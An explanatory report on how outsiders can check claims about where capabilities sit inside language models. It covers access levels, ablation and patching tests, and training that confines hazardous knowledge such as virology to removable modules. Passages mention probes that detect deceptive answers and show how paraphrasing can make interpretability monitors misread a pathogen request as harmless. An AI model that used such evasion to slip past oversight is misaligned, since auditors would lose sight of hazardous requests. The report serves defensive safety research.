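# Checking claims about where capabilities and representations sit inside AI models, and the limits that confidentiality sets

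## What it means to say that something is located inside a model, and who can look

A localisation claim says that a capability or piece of information sits in a named part of an AI model. Developers of language models publish such claims about their own products, and safety measures can depend on them. If signs that a model has recognised a test appear in a known part, an evaluator can monitor that part. If a skill useful for making weapons sits in a part that can be removed without damaging the rest of the model, the developer can remove it before outsiders use the model. Checking a localisation claim requires access to some combination of the model's internals, the method and the training data, much of which developers keep private.

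### How a language model turns text into numbers and back

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a score for every token that might come next. Software then uses those scores to pick a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

A model's weights are numbers that training fixes, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Anyone with a copy of the weights and the code to run them has the model. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes each input. They change with every prompt, and nobody sees them unless someone records them.

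Most of today's large language models are transformers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, briefly describes the design. At each token position, the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers that researchers call the residual stream. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from its current value and adds the result back in, so the stream works as a memory that all the layers share. At the first layer, the vector encodes little more than which token is at that position. After the last layer, a fixed table of weights called the unembedding matrix converts the vector into scores for the next token. Most localisation claims are about the computation between these two points.

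Each layer has many attention heads, which bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and a feed-forward block, also called an MLP, which then works on each position separately. Some models replace the single block with a set of smaller ones, called experts, and a router that picks a few experts for each token. The name is a little misleading, because an expert need not specialise in any subject that a person would recognise. The router learns its choices during training, and nobody assigns chemistry to one expert and French to another.

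Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary of the same research, illustrates the layers with the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which Claude answers with 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the researchers found a pattern in the activations partway through the layers that they could translate as "spider". When they replaced it with the pattern for "ant", Claude answered 6.

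### What a localisation claim asserts

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how models carry out their computations. A 2026 survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describes the aim of localisation as finding the layers, components or subspaces whose activations causally relate to a capability or behaviour. A subspace is a set of directions in the residual stream, and a direction is a pattern across the stream's numbers, such as the one that represents "spider".

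The named part can be as small as a single attention head. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) makes claims about individual heads in Llama 3.1 8B. Nikankin and colleagues had earlier found that head 21 in layer 16 tends to attend to the first number in an arithmetic problem and head 13 in layer 15 to the second. The newer method picked out the same two heads without starting from that analysis. Meta has released the model's weights, and anyone who has them can examine these heads.

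Two larger claims will come up repeatedly. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that concepts Claude Sonnet 4.5 could put into words, but hasn't yet, are readable in a middle band of its layers, from about 38% to 92% of the way through. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models in which hazardous knowledge, for instance of virology, sits in an add-on module that an operator can switch off.

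Anthropic's researchers found the middle band in a model that already existed, whereas the training procedure put virology in the virology module by steering the virology texts there. The claim about the module also covers more of the model. Concepts can be readable in the middle layers whether or not they are present elsewhere, but removing a module removes a capability only if little of that capability is present anywhere else. Otherwise someone could bring it back with a little further training.

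It is harder to show that a mechanism is absent from part of a model than to show that it is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cautions that even when one component has a dramatic effect, most of the mechanism may still lie elsewhere. The survey also warns that knowing where information is located does not reveal how the model computes or represents it.

Whether a concept appears to be present in a layer depends on the tool used to look for it. Anthropic's researchers used a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer and each token in the vocabulary, it estimates how much a small nudge to the residual stream would raise the model's score for that token, now or later in the text, averaged over a thousand prompts. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readings were mostly noise. The researchers acknowledge that this could mean either that those layers hold no such concepts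 or that the lens does not work there. As a check that did not use the lens, they fed the model a blend of two country names and varied the proportions. In early layers the activations shifted smoothly with the blend, but from about 38% of the way through the layers they jumped to one country or the other. This is decent evidence that something changes at that depth, but it does not rule out readable concepts in earlier layers that the lens misses, a possibility the researchers leave open.

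### Reproducing, replicating, verifying

People use "reproduce", "replicate" and "verify" loosely, which does harm here. Reproducing a result means running the same analysis on the same model with the same data and getting the same answer. Replicating it means looking for it in another model or with new data. Verifying a claim means establishing that the stated result holds for the stated model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines verification in much the same way, as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true.

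None of these checks can substitute for the others. Reproducing a result repeats any mistakes in the method, so a lens that cannot detect concepts in early layers will miss them again on the second run. Successfully replicating a finding in a second model suggests that it is not a quirk of the first, but does not show whether the developer described the first model correctly. A failed replication may only mean that the two models differ.

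*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tried to replicate a published result about how a language model plans the rhymes in a poem, using open models, and partly succeeded. The curve had the same shape as in the original figure, but no probe found the internal features that the original work had described at the line break, which represented the planned word. The paper says it "reproduced" the shape. In this report's terms, it replicated the behaviour but not the mechanism, and this neither strengthens nor weakens the claim about the original model.

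Checking a claim also requires knowing which model it is about, and a product name does not identify the version. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, call this the versioning problem. In their example, researchers tested whether the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could recognise prime numbers, and scores changed by as much as 60% between March and June. OpenAI has since withdrawn both versions of GPT-3.5, so outsiders can no longer repeat the research on them.

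Publication rules do little to make authors let others check their claims. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, requires authors to fill in a checklist. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) includes a copy. Authors need not release code. For closed models, NeurIPS accepts limited access but says other researchers should have "some path to reproducing or verifying the results". The wording allows either, and authors may describe their own arrangement.

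### Closed models, open weights and four kinds of access

A closed model, or closed-weight model, is one that outsiders can access only through an interface, while the developer keeps the weights and code. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and copy. Open weights usually come without the training data, but Michaelov and colleagues name Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM as models released with their data, training code and intermediate checkpoints. A model that is closed to the public can still be open to its developer's researchers, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 is to the Anthropic researchers who studied it.

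A person can have more access to a model than the public but less than the developer's staff. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) supplied the usual vocabulary for levels of access. With black-box access, a person can send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals. White-box access gives full access to the system, including weights, activations and gradients (the numbers that describe how a small change in one part of the model would change the result), with the freedom to train the model further. Outside-the-box access covers material around the model, such as source code, documentation, training data and the findings of internal evaluations.

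They also describe "de facto white-box access", in which a person can run any procedure on the model indirectly but cannot copy its weights. They judge this sufficient for interpretability work and further training. Of the techniques they compare, only copying the weights requires full white-box access. An outsider can therefore in principle test what is inside a model without taking a copy of it, and much of the practical work on confidential checking relies on this.

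Later authors have kept the labels "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box" but changed what each one covers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort some items quite differently from Brundage and colleagues, although the two papers came out in the same month.

| What the outsider gets | Casper and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues |
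|---|---|---|---|
| The model's written reasoning (chain of thought) | not placed | black-box | grey-box |
| Output probabilities or raw scores (logits) | grey-box | grey-box | grey-box |
| Further training on the outsider's own data | white-box | grey-box | listed, but at no particular level |
| Training data | outside-the-box | a separate heading, "model information" | white-box |

Because of this disagreement, an evaluator with "grey-box access" may have trained the model on data they chose, or may only have read its reasoning, which reveals nothing about layers or modules. The label is nearly useless to someone reading an audit unless the audit lists what the evaluator could do.

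The rest of this report uses the definitions of Brundage and colleagues, with one exception: black-box access means outputs only, grey-box access means some view of the internals short of the full weights, and white-box access means all weights, activations and architecture. Brundage and colleagues also count training data as part of white-box access, but a developer can hand over the weights and keep the data, as most open-weight releases show. This report therefore follows Casper and colleagues in grouping training data with source code and internal test results under outside-the-box access.

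Black-box access, which Brundage and colleagues say is what most third-party evaluators currently get, is of little help with either of the two claims above. Computing the Jacobian lens requires gradients, to trace effects backwards from the last layer to each earlier one, and applying it requires recorded activations. Anthropic released code for the method and, with the interpretability platform Neuronpedia, a demonstration on open-weight models. Anyone can use these releases to look for a middle band in an open model, but not in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no closed model whose provider gave users access to its internal states.

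An outsider who wants more than a correlation has to be able to change a model's activations and observe the effects. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey that compares methods for locating things in models, rates those that rely on repeated interventions as the strongest support for causal claims. The lightweight methods, which measure how large an activation is or which words it resembles, mostly yield correlations.

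Suppose a developer says it has switched off the virology module in a closed model. An outsider asks a virology question and gets no useful answer. The module may be off, but it may also be that a filter blocked the answer, a hidden system prompt prohibited it, or training taught the model to refuse while leaving the knowledge intact. Michaelov and colleagues call this the credit assignment problem. Users interact with a language model combined with other software, and the output does not show which component produced it. To separate the explanations, an outsider would want to run the model without its filters, switch the module on and off, and try to train the capability back in. It would also help to compare the model with one that had never seen the virology data, which requires either the data or the developer's cooperation.

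Michaelov and colleagues conclude that a closed model is never enough for mechanistic interpretability, and that an open-weight model is enough only sometimes, because some questions also require the training data or training code. So the evidence needed to check a claim about a closed model is in the weights, activations, data and code that its developer does not release, for commercial reasons, for security or because of duties to others.

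## The tests a localisation claim must pass, and the materials each test needs

The amount of this material an outsider needs depends on how much the developer has claimed. "The model's virology knowledge is in part S" could mean any of five things, and good evidence for the weakest gives almost no support to the strongest.

### Five claims about one part of a model

The weakest claim is that the information can be read from S. The usual test is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations from S to predict something about the input, such as whether the text concerns a virus. If the probe does well on held-out examples, S carries the information, but the model may not use it. The same probe might do as well elsewhere in the model, so a careful researcher tries it there too.

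Necessity is the claim that the model needs S for some task T. A researcher tests it by ablating S and checking whether the score on T falls. Sufficiency is the claim that S can do T on its own, which the researcher tests by ablating everything else and checking whether the model still scores as well. A less disruptive test of sufficiency is patching, in which the researcher copies the activations of S from a run where the model answers correctly into a run where it doesn't, and checks whether the model now answers correctly.

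S can be necessary without being sufficient, because it may perform one essential step while other parts perform the rest. It can also be sufficient without being necessary, if the model can reach the same answer another way. So a later claim among the five does not always imply the earlier ones. Their order roughly reflects how much a safety measure could rely on each.

Specificity is the claim that S serves T and little else. To test it, the researcher ablates S and runs tasks unrelated to T. If the claim is true, scores on those tasks should barely change. Without specificity, a developer who deletes S to remove T would also damage other capabilities that the product needs.

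The strongest claim is that removing S leaves no usable trace of T. To test this, the researcher deletes S and then tries to restore T with a little further training. Some recovery is likely because the new data itself teaches the model something about T, so the researcher gives the same training to a filtered baseline and compares the two. Of the five claims, only this one concerns everything outside S. Developers make it when they train a model to keep hazardous knowledge in a removable module.

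### Measuring an ablation

The basic quantity is a subtraction:

effect of S on T = score on T with S − score on T without S

To test a model "without S", some researchers set the outputs of S to zero, and others replace them with an average. The two methods can have different effects, so researchers should state which one they used.

A large effect proves little by itself, since damage to any part of a model may lower its scores. The remedy is to ablate random parts of the same size and kind, and subtract:

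net effect of S = effect of S on T − mean effect on T of the random parts

The individual random draws matter as well as their mean, because a single draw that happened to include a head nearly everything depends on would inflate the mean and make S look less important than it is. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* describes such "universal heads". Zeroing one in the second layer of Llama 3.1 8B lowered scores by 81 points on maths, 63 on code and 38 on general benchmarks. The ablated model repeated sentences from its own reasoning and answered every problem in one coding test with the same function for detecting prime numbers.

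The same head also shows why specificity needs its own test. Anyone who measured only maths would have called it a maths head.

For the removal claim, the researcher measures how much of the lost score comes back:

share recovered = (score after retraining − score without S) ÷ (score with S − score without S)

Any capable model can learn virology if it is trained on enough data. Readers can therefore interpret a recovery figure only if they also know how much retraining produced it and how a filtered baseline performs after the same amount.

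### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer says that a model's skill at multiple-choice virology questions sits in S, a set of eight of the model's thousand attention heads. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Every number in this table is invented.

| Model (invented numbers) | Virology score, % | General tasks, % |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 80 | 74 |
| S ablated | 35 | 73 |
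| Eight random heads ablated, mean of 20 draws | 77 | 73 |
| S ablated, then retrained on 500 virology examples | 74 | 73 |
| Filtered baseline | 30 | 74 |
| Filtered baseline, same retraining | 41 | 74 |

Ablating S lowers the virology score by 45 points. Ablating random heads lowers it by 3, so the net effect is 42 points. Ablating S lowers scores on general tasks by one point. On these figures, S comfortably passes the necessity test and also passes the specificity test.

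The researcher then retrains the ablated model on 500 examples, and it recovers 39 of the 45 lost points (87%). The filtered baseline gains only 11 points from the same examples, so the examples alone cannot explain most of the recovery. The model must have kept something useful outside S. The eight heads may have retrieved virology facts stored in the feed-forward blocks, and retraining may have built another way to retrieve them. If S had passed the removal test, the retrained model would have scored near 41.

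An outsider who could ablate S but not retrain the model would have reported a success. If they could retrain it but had no baseline, they would have had to argue about whether 500 examples are enough to teach virology from scratch.

### Five heads out of a thousand

The compressed-sensing study is a good example of the middle tests applied on a fairly large scale. It covered six models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters and between 512 and 1,920 attention heads each. In each model, the researchers looked for the five heads that mattered most for maths, for writing code, for swearing and for rhyming.

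A one-by-one search zeroes each head in turn, leaves the most damaging one zeroed, and repeats. On Llama 3.1 8B, choosing five heads this way takes 5,120 runs of the test. The researchers instead zeroed random batches of heads, recorded the score for each batch, and fitted a regression to estimate how much of the damage each head caused. A penalty in the regression pushes most heads' estimates to zero. With 100 or 200 batches, the preferred version of this method did nearly as well as the one-by-one search on some tasks and clearly worse on others. The method assumes that few heads matter for any one task and that the effects of removing several heads roughly add up. Backup heads would make the second assumption less accurate, because removing either of two interchangeable heads does no harm while removing both does a lot.

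Zeroing the five heads lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 60.5 percentage points in Qwen 2.5 7B and 40.6 in Llama 3.1 8B, while the average over four general benchmarks fell by about one point in each model. Zeroing heads found with GSM8K also lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on a separate arithmetic test by 60 points, so their effect was not limited to one dataset. The effect on code was less consistent, with a loss of 49 points in one Qwen model and 7 in the smallest Llama. Some results varied widely across the three random seeds. The drop in swearing for Qwen 2.5 14B, for example, averaged 32.6 points with a standard deviation of 30.2.

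This is good evidence of necessity. The evidence of specificity is a little weaker than the one-point figures suggest, because the researchers filtered out universal heads before drawing up the final lists. The main results also compare the five heads with the intact model rather than with five random heads, although the regression partly makes up for this because its random batches include every head. The task's heads were not sufficient, since performance was poor when the researchers kept them and zeroed most of the others. The researchers did not set out to test removal, and they distinguish their work from unlearning, which aims to remove knowledge from a model reliably.

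The result most relevant to safety is also the least clear-cut. The researchers tried the method on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama 3.1 8B, no method they tried produced a large drop in performance. In the two smaller Llama models, one or two heads accounted for most of the performance, but the heads were the same for all three subjects, and zeroing them also ruined performance on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam in a very similar format. The researchers suspect that these heads handle knowledge-based multiple-choice questions in general. A developer who tested only on WMDP could have announced, in good faith, that it had found where the model keeps its hazardous knowledge.

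### Why a successful edit is weak evidence

Many researchers confirm a location by changing the model there. If rewriting some weights in S makes the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it seems natural to conclude that S held the fact that the tower is in Paris.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested that inference. They located facts with causal tracing, a form of patching. In their example, a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.92. Adding noise to the words "The Space Needle" cuts this to 0.001. The researcher then copies activations from the clean run into the noisy one, a few neighbouring layers at a time, and records how much of the probability returns. Layers that restore most of it must carry the fact.

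"Does Localization Inform Editing?" (Hase et al., 2023) traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and then overwrote each fact with a false one at several different layers. The editing method, ROME, changes one weight matrix in one feed-forward block. Edits did not work best in the layers with the strongest traces, as they should have if tracing showed where to edit. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised that to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, stronger traces went with slightly worse edits.

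Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with three more editing methods and with other goals, including erasing a fact instead of replacing it. Tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation in editing success. These further tests were needed because ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer tested except the last, so its results alone left tracing little to predict. The erasure result matters most for removal claims, because it means the place where tracing finds a fact need not be the best place to delete it.

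In their view, tracing shows where a model carries a fact as it processes a prompt, while editing shows where someone can change what the model says, and these places differ. They don't conclude that tracing is wrong. Later layers build on everything that earlier layers have written to the residual stream, so an edit in one place may override what the model has stored in another.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested a localisation claim against random controls. They repeated an earlier experiment that used probes to pick 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in a 7-billion-parameter model, then nudged the activations of those heads to make the model's answers more truthful. At first the results seemed to support the claim strongly, because the same kind of nudge at 16 randomly chosen heads had much less effect, and the difference was far too large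 to be chance.

Then they replaced the nudge with the best edit they could find at each location, using a fine-tuning method confined to the chosen heads. With this method, the random heads often did as well as the selected ones, and both came close to unrestricted fine-tuning. They also tried 24 randomly drawn heads one at a time. Five of these were each enough to produce the intended effect, and none of the five had scored well on the probe. The earlier gap between selected and random heads had probably arisen because the probe and the nudge used the same activation statistics, so the nudge was bound to suit the heads selected with the probe.

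A random control is therefore informative only if the developer tunes the edit as carefully at the random locations as at S. Otherwise, S can look special even when it isn't. Ablation results suffer less from this problem, because adding a behaviour may be possible almost anywhere, but removing one requires damaging something the model was using.

### When every head matters

Benchmark scores are averages, and a part that reproduces a behaviour 99% of the time may still not be the whole mechanism. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) set a stricter standard for sufficiency. It tested circuits, which are small sets of components and the connections between them, with everything else in the model set to zero. The tests used a solver, a program that either proves a statement for every input in a declared set or returns a counterexample.

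In one of the two tiny tasks, the model has to close a quotation with the same mark, single or double, that opened it. In the other, it has to close a square or curly bracket. Somani used a model the size of GPT-2, with 144 attention heads, and had altered its design to make the mathematics easier for a solver.

He began in the usual way, searching for a small circuit on one set of prompts and then testing it only once on a fresh set. His first bracket circuit was perfect on the 256 prompts he had used to find it and got 247 of 256 fresh ones right. He moved all those prompts into the search set, tried again, and got 255 of 256. On the next attempt the circuit got all 512 fresh prompts right, but it had grown to 340 connections and included all 144 heads, so knowing that the bracket skill is in this circuit gives almost no information about where the skill is located.

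Somani got a better result on the quotation task, but only after changing the model. His search found a circuit with 17 connections, which failed on one of the 512 fresh prompts. He then replaced the attention patterns of the heads involved with short, readable programs and retrained only the programs' input and output weights. This produced a circuit with three connections, and the solver confirmed four properties of it on 1,280 listed prompts: the circuit always makes the same choice as a simple written rule, irrelevant changes to the text don't alter that choice, cutting any one of the three connections breaks the circuit on 640 of the prompts, and small disturbances to the final activations never flip the choice. The whole check took 67 seconds.

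Somani acknowledges that he verified an object he had built, and that the original model may not work this way. It probably doesn't, or not only this way, because when he zeroed the two heads the search had picked out, before any retraining, the model still got 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts right by some other route. An outsider who ran only the ablation test would have concluded that the two heads hardly mattered. The two tasks call for the same operation on different symbols, so task difficulty doesn't explain why only one of the circuits could be small.

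In his pilot study, both circuits looked exact. The 128 test prompts were actually 16 templates repeated eight times each, which nobody could have discovered without seeing the prompts.

### Passing the tests with the wrong explanation

An explanation can match a model's behaviour on every example tried and still be wrong about how the model works. Somani, for example, proposed a short program to describe how another quotation circuit behaves, and it matched the circuit on all the examples he had used to choose it. The solver then found a three-symbol input for which the circuit picks a single quotation mark and the program picks a double one.

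*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) applies the objection to readout tools. It studies sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's residual stream from a short list of active features with human-readable labels, and transcoders, which do the same for the output of a feed-forward block. Developers usually test such tools by how well they rebuild activations from ordinary text. Ladner and Althoff changed the text slightly. In their leading example, the features for the original request suggest that someone is cultivating a pathogen. After words are swapped for synonyms, the most active features point to workplace culture, and an auditor who relied on them would let the request through.

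They repeated this on five families of open-weight models and measured how far the twenty most active features overlapped before and after the change. After a single synonym swap, the overlap in the worst layer for GPT-2's sparse autoencoder fell to 0.27, where 1 means identical lists. After a full paraphrase it was 0.05, or about two shared features out of twenty. The other tools changed less after a single synonym swap, with worst-layer overlaps between 0.37 and 0.70. Neither kind of tool is the Jacobian lens, so these figures aren't direct evidence about Anthropic's middle band.

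A tool must give stable readings, and it must also be faithful, meaning that its output stays close to what the model computes. Ladner and Althoff point out that a tool whose features never changed would get a perfect stability score but provide no information about the model.

One proposed remedy is to replace the sample with a guarantee. A verification program calculates an upper bound on the difference between the tool's output and the model's across a whole region of activations around a sentence. For GPT-2, the gap grew in the later layers, arguably until the readings there meant little. The other remedy is to train the tool to reduce that bound. For a sparse autoencoder at layer 6, this cut the bound by about 90% and left fewer features active at a time, which also made the readings simpler.

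Even then, the program could guarantee only that two or three of the top twenty features would survive the rewording. Some of that instability may come from the model rather than the tool. GPT-2's next-word prediction changed for 21% of the rewordings that swapped one word for a synonym, and a faithful tool should register such changes. A faithful tool can also be incomplete, because it may have no feature for the thing an auditor is worried about. The guarantees cover single layers, mostly of GPT-2, an old and small model.

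A simpler reply is to use the tool only to suggest where to look. If a readout suggests that a concept sits in S, an outsider can ablate or patch S in the model itself and watch the output, as Anthropic's researchers did when they swapped "spider" for "ant". This works well for claims of necessity. It works less well for claims that something is absent, because nobody thinks to test the places the tool misses.

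### What an outsider needs for each test

The table lists the materials for each test. "Yes" means the test requires the item, and "helps" means the outsider can run the test without it but will learn less. The last column gives the kind of access that supplies the item.

| Item | Readable | Necessary | Sufficient | Specific | No trace left | Access that supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
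| Recorded activations | yes | helps | yes, for patching | helps | helps | grey-box or white-box |
| Weights, or a way to ablate and patch on request | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | white-box |
| Ability to retrain the model | no | no | no | no | yes | white-box |
| Exact boundaries of S | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | outside-the-box |
| Prompts | yes | yes | yes | yes, with general tasks | yes | outside-the-box |
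| Scoring code | helps | yes | yes | yes | yes | outside-the-box |
| Readout tool | yes, if the claim rests on one | helps | helps | helps | helps | outside-the-box |
| Random seeds | helps | helps | helps | helps | helps | outside-the-box |
| Failed attempts | helps | helps | helps | helps | helps | outside-the-box |
| Filtered baseline | no | no | no | no | yes | white-box access to a second model |
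| Training data | helps | no | no | no | helps; yes if the outsider must train the baseline | outside-the-box |

Black-box access provides none of the materials in the table, and grey-box access may provide only those in the first row. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) describes one line of research in which probes caught 95% to 99% of a model's deceptive answers at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Running the probes required weights, activations and a held-out set of probe examples, none of which independent evaluators can obtain under current rules.

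They also rank access levels from behavioural tests up to white-box access, with outside-the-box access near the bottom. This ranking is misleading for localisation claims, because most tests need both the weights and the developer's documents. Without the documents, someone with all the weights doesn't know which heads the developer meant by S. The documents aren't enough on their own either, because ablation requires the weights.

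An outsider can replace some of the documents with their own work. If they write new prompts and a new scoring program, they are replicating the result on new data rather than reproducing it, which may be the better test. But if the replication fails, nobody will know whether the problem was the claim or the new prompts.

The boundaries of S are harder to replace because they are specific to one model. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* compares small models trained identically except for the random seed. Heads that attend to the previous word appeared at about the same stage of training in every model, but their positions varied much more. "Layer 16, head 21" therefore identifies a location in one model and may mean nothing in another. The paper lists several other ways in which two models could share a mechanism, such as having parts that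 do the same job or that connect to their neighbours in the same way. Anyone who claims that a finding carries over to another model should specify which of these they mean.

The analysis has its own random seeds. In the compressed-sensing study, the seed determines which heads go into which batch, and on average a run of 100 batches recovered only a third of the top five maths heads found by the one-by-one search. Two honest teams could therefore publish different lists, and without the seeds neither could tell whether the difference came from chance or a mistake. Michaelov and colleagues warn that even with the seeds and the weights, differences in hardware, software versions and numerical precision can change how a model behaves.

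Readers need to know about failed attempts to judge whether a successful one could be due to chance. If a test wrongly passes one irrelevant part in twenty, a developer who tries a hundred irrelevant parts should expect about five false passes. If the published claim describes only the best of them, readers can't find out how many parts the developer tried without seeing its own records.

### What the NeurIPS checklist asks

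NeurIPS rejects papers submitted without the checklist, without sending them to review. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to each question and may add a sentence or two of justification (NeurIPS, 2022). Reviewers treat the answers as one factor among several, and a "no" to some questions is typically not grounds for rejection (NeurIPS, 2026).

The copy of the checklist in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability* lets authors support reproducibility by releasing code and data, publishing a model checkpoint, writing detailed instructions, or giving access to a hosted model. For a closed model, hosted access is sensible for claims about benchmark scores but nearly useless for claims about layers or heads, because a chat window supports none of the five tests. Authors could still honestly report that they had met the checklist's reproducibility item. The checklist has no questions about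 who can switch S off, whether a filtered baseline exists, or how many other parts the authors tried.

The conference's other rules help a little more. NeurIPS strongly encourages authors to submit the code behind their main results and has reviewers keep it confidential, so a developer can share code without publishing it. NeurIPS also now lists negative results as a type of contribution, though it sets a high bar for their significance and originality. It made reproducibility an official track with *MLRC 2026* (2026), which gives more standing to papers that repeat other people's work. But anyone writing such a paper on a localisation claim about a closed model would still need the developer to supply the materials in most rows of the table.

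## Confining a capability to a removable part during training

The tests above are used to find where a capability sits in a finished model. A developer can also choose the location before training and then train the model so that the capability develops there, as Roland and colleagues did with their virology module. The developer knows the boundaries of S from the start, but still has to show that the capability went into S and that little of it went anywhere else.

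### How gradient routing works

Ordinary training uses gradients to adjust all the model's weights slightly after each batch of text. Because any text can change any weight, knowledge of a subject such as virology usually ends up mixed in with everything else the model learns.

Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, controls which weights a text can change. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a variant called Selective GradienT Masking (SGTM), which works like this:

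1. The developer reserves a few attention heads and feed-forward neurons in every layer for a target field, such as biology.
2. The developer labels some training texts as target text and some as general text, and leaves the rest unlabelled.
3. On target text, the whole model makes the prediction, but the software sets the gradients of all other weights to zero, so only the reserved weights change.
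4. On general text, the software switches the reserved weights off, so the rest of the model learns to manage without them.
5. On unlabelled text, the whole model takes part and any weight can change.
6. After training, the developer deletes the reserved weights by setting them to zero.

Step 5 could undermine the scheme, because unlabelled biology texts could teach biology to the whole model. Cloud and colleagues conjectured that the reserved weights would absorb most of that learning. Once those weights have specialised in biology, they contribute most to the model's predictions on any biology text, so they also receive most of the correction.

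Shilov and colleagues found some support for this when they measured the gradients in a model with Spanish confined to its reserved weights. Without any masking, Spanish text produced much larger gradients in the reserved weights than English text did. In the other weights, the two languages produced gradients of similar size. Gradient size therefore can't fully explain why so little Spanish ended up outside the reserved weights, and the researchers suspect that gradient direction matters too.

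### Spanish stories and Wikipedia biology

The Spanish experiment used a model with 64 million parameters, trained on children's stories in English and machine translations of them into Spanish. The reserved part was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 feed-forward neurons in each layer. The researchers then withheld the labels from some of the Spanish text to see how much the model would learn from it outside the reserved part.

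With a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled, the model saw 144 million Spanish tokens without masking. After the removable part was deleted, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of about 0.7%. Data filtering removes labelled Spanish text before training, so the whole model would still have trained on all 144 million unlabelled tokens. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. It was lower in larger models, though the largest was tiny by current standards.

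Spanish is easy to separate from English because the two languages share few words, but biology is a harder test because it overlaps with medicine and chemistry. For that test, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, using Wikipedia's topic classifier to label the articles. For comparison, they trained two baseline models on filtered data, one without the biology articles and one also without those on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

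They converted each result into the share of an ordinary model's training compute needed to predict the same text equally well. A low figure for biology means that little of the model's capability in biology remains.

| Model | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM, after deletion | 1% | 62% | 95% |
| Filtered: no biology | 4–5% | 93% | 110% |
| Filtered: no biology or related fields | 4–5% | 33% | 115% |

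The filtered models score above 100% on general topics because more general text replaced the filtered-out text in their training. SGTM removed slightly more biology than either filter but reduced performance on general topics by about 5%. Its removal was also harder to reverse than that of RMU, a method that suppresses knowledge after training. The SGTM model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to return to the ordinary model's level, the same as the stricter filtered baseline, while a model treated with RMU needed 13 million.

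These figures are good evidence that the final model lacked biology knowledge, but not that the reserved part had ever held much of it. The SGTM model was already weak at biology before the deletion, which took it from 15% to 1% on the same scale. Most of the shortfall therefore came from biology the model had never learned.

An appendix describes a looser version with a larger reserved part, in which biology text could also change some of the shared weights. It scored 70% on biology before deletion and 12% after. That drop is much stronger evidence about location, although this version leaves more biology behind than filtering does. A reader who saw only the scores after deletion would prefer the first version and might well conclude that it had localised biology better.

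### Four fields in one training run

Roland and colleagues' method, GRAM ("gradient-routed auxiliary modules"), adds a small block of extra neurons to every layer for each target field. Text from a field always updates that field's module, but updates the general weights only some of the time. In the main experiment on real data, the general weights could learn from about half of the virology text, although Anthropic's plain-language account, *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, describes them as frozen while the model learns from it. In a small test model, letting text from target fields always update the general weights, rather than never, raised the score on supposedly removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89.

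That score, the compute ratio, is similar to the percentages in the table above. An ordinary model, trained on all the data, needed that fraction of its training to predict the same text equally well. A ratio of 1 means no loss of performance.

The small model had 26 million parameters and learned from children's stories on 48 topics, four of which had their own modules. With a topic's module off, the average ratio for that topic was 0.77. Roland and colleagues also trained models that never saw those topics, and these averaged 0.78, so 0.77 was about as low as removal would go. Stories about aliens are enough like other stories that a model can predict them fairly well without having read any. Without the filtered baselines, 0.77 would have looked like a failure.

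The more realistic test used models with 800 million parameters and four fields: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and the programming language Lisp, a harmless stand-in for specialised code. Each field supplied about 40 million tokens, compared with 16 billion tokens of general text. The general text included ordinary scientific papers in the same format, so that a model without the virology module wouldn't do badly on virology just because it had never seen a paper.

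GRAM performed close to the filtered baselines on general text, on the fields it kept and on the fields it removed. It also resisted relearning about as well as they did, whereas a model treated with MaxEnt, a method applied after training, recovered most of what it had lost. The relearning test was small, and Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with more resources to recover some capability even from a filtered model.

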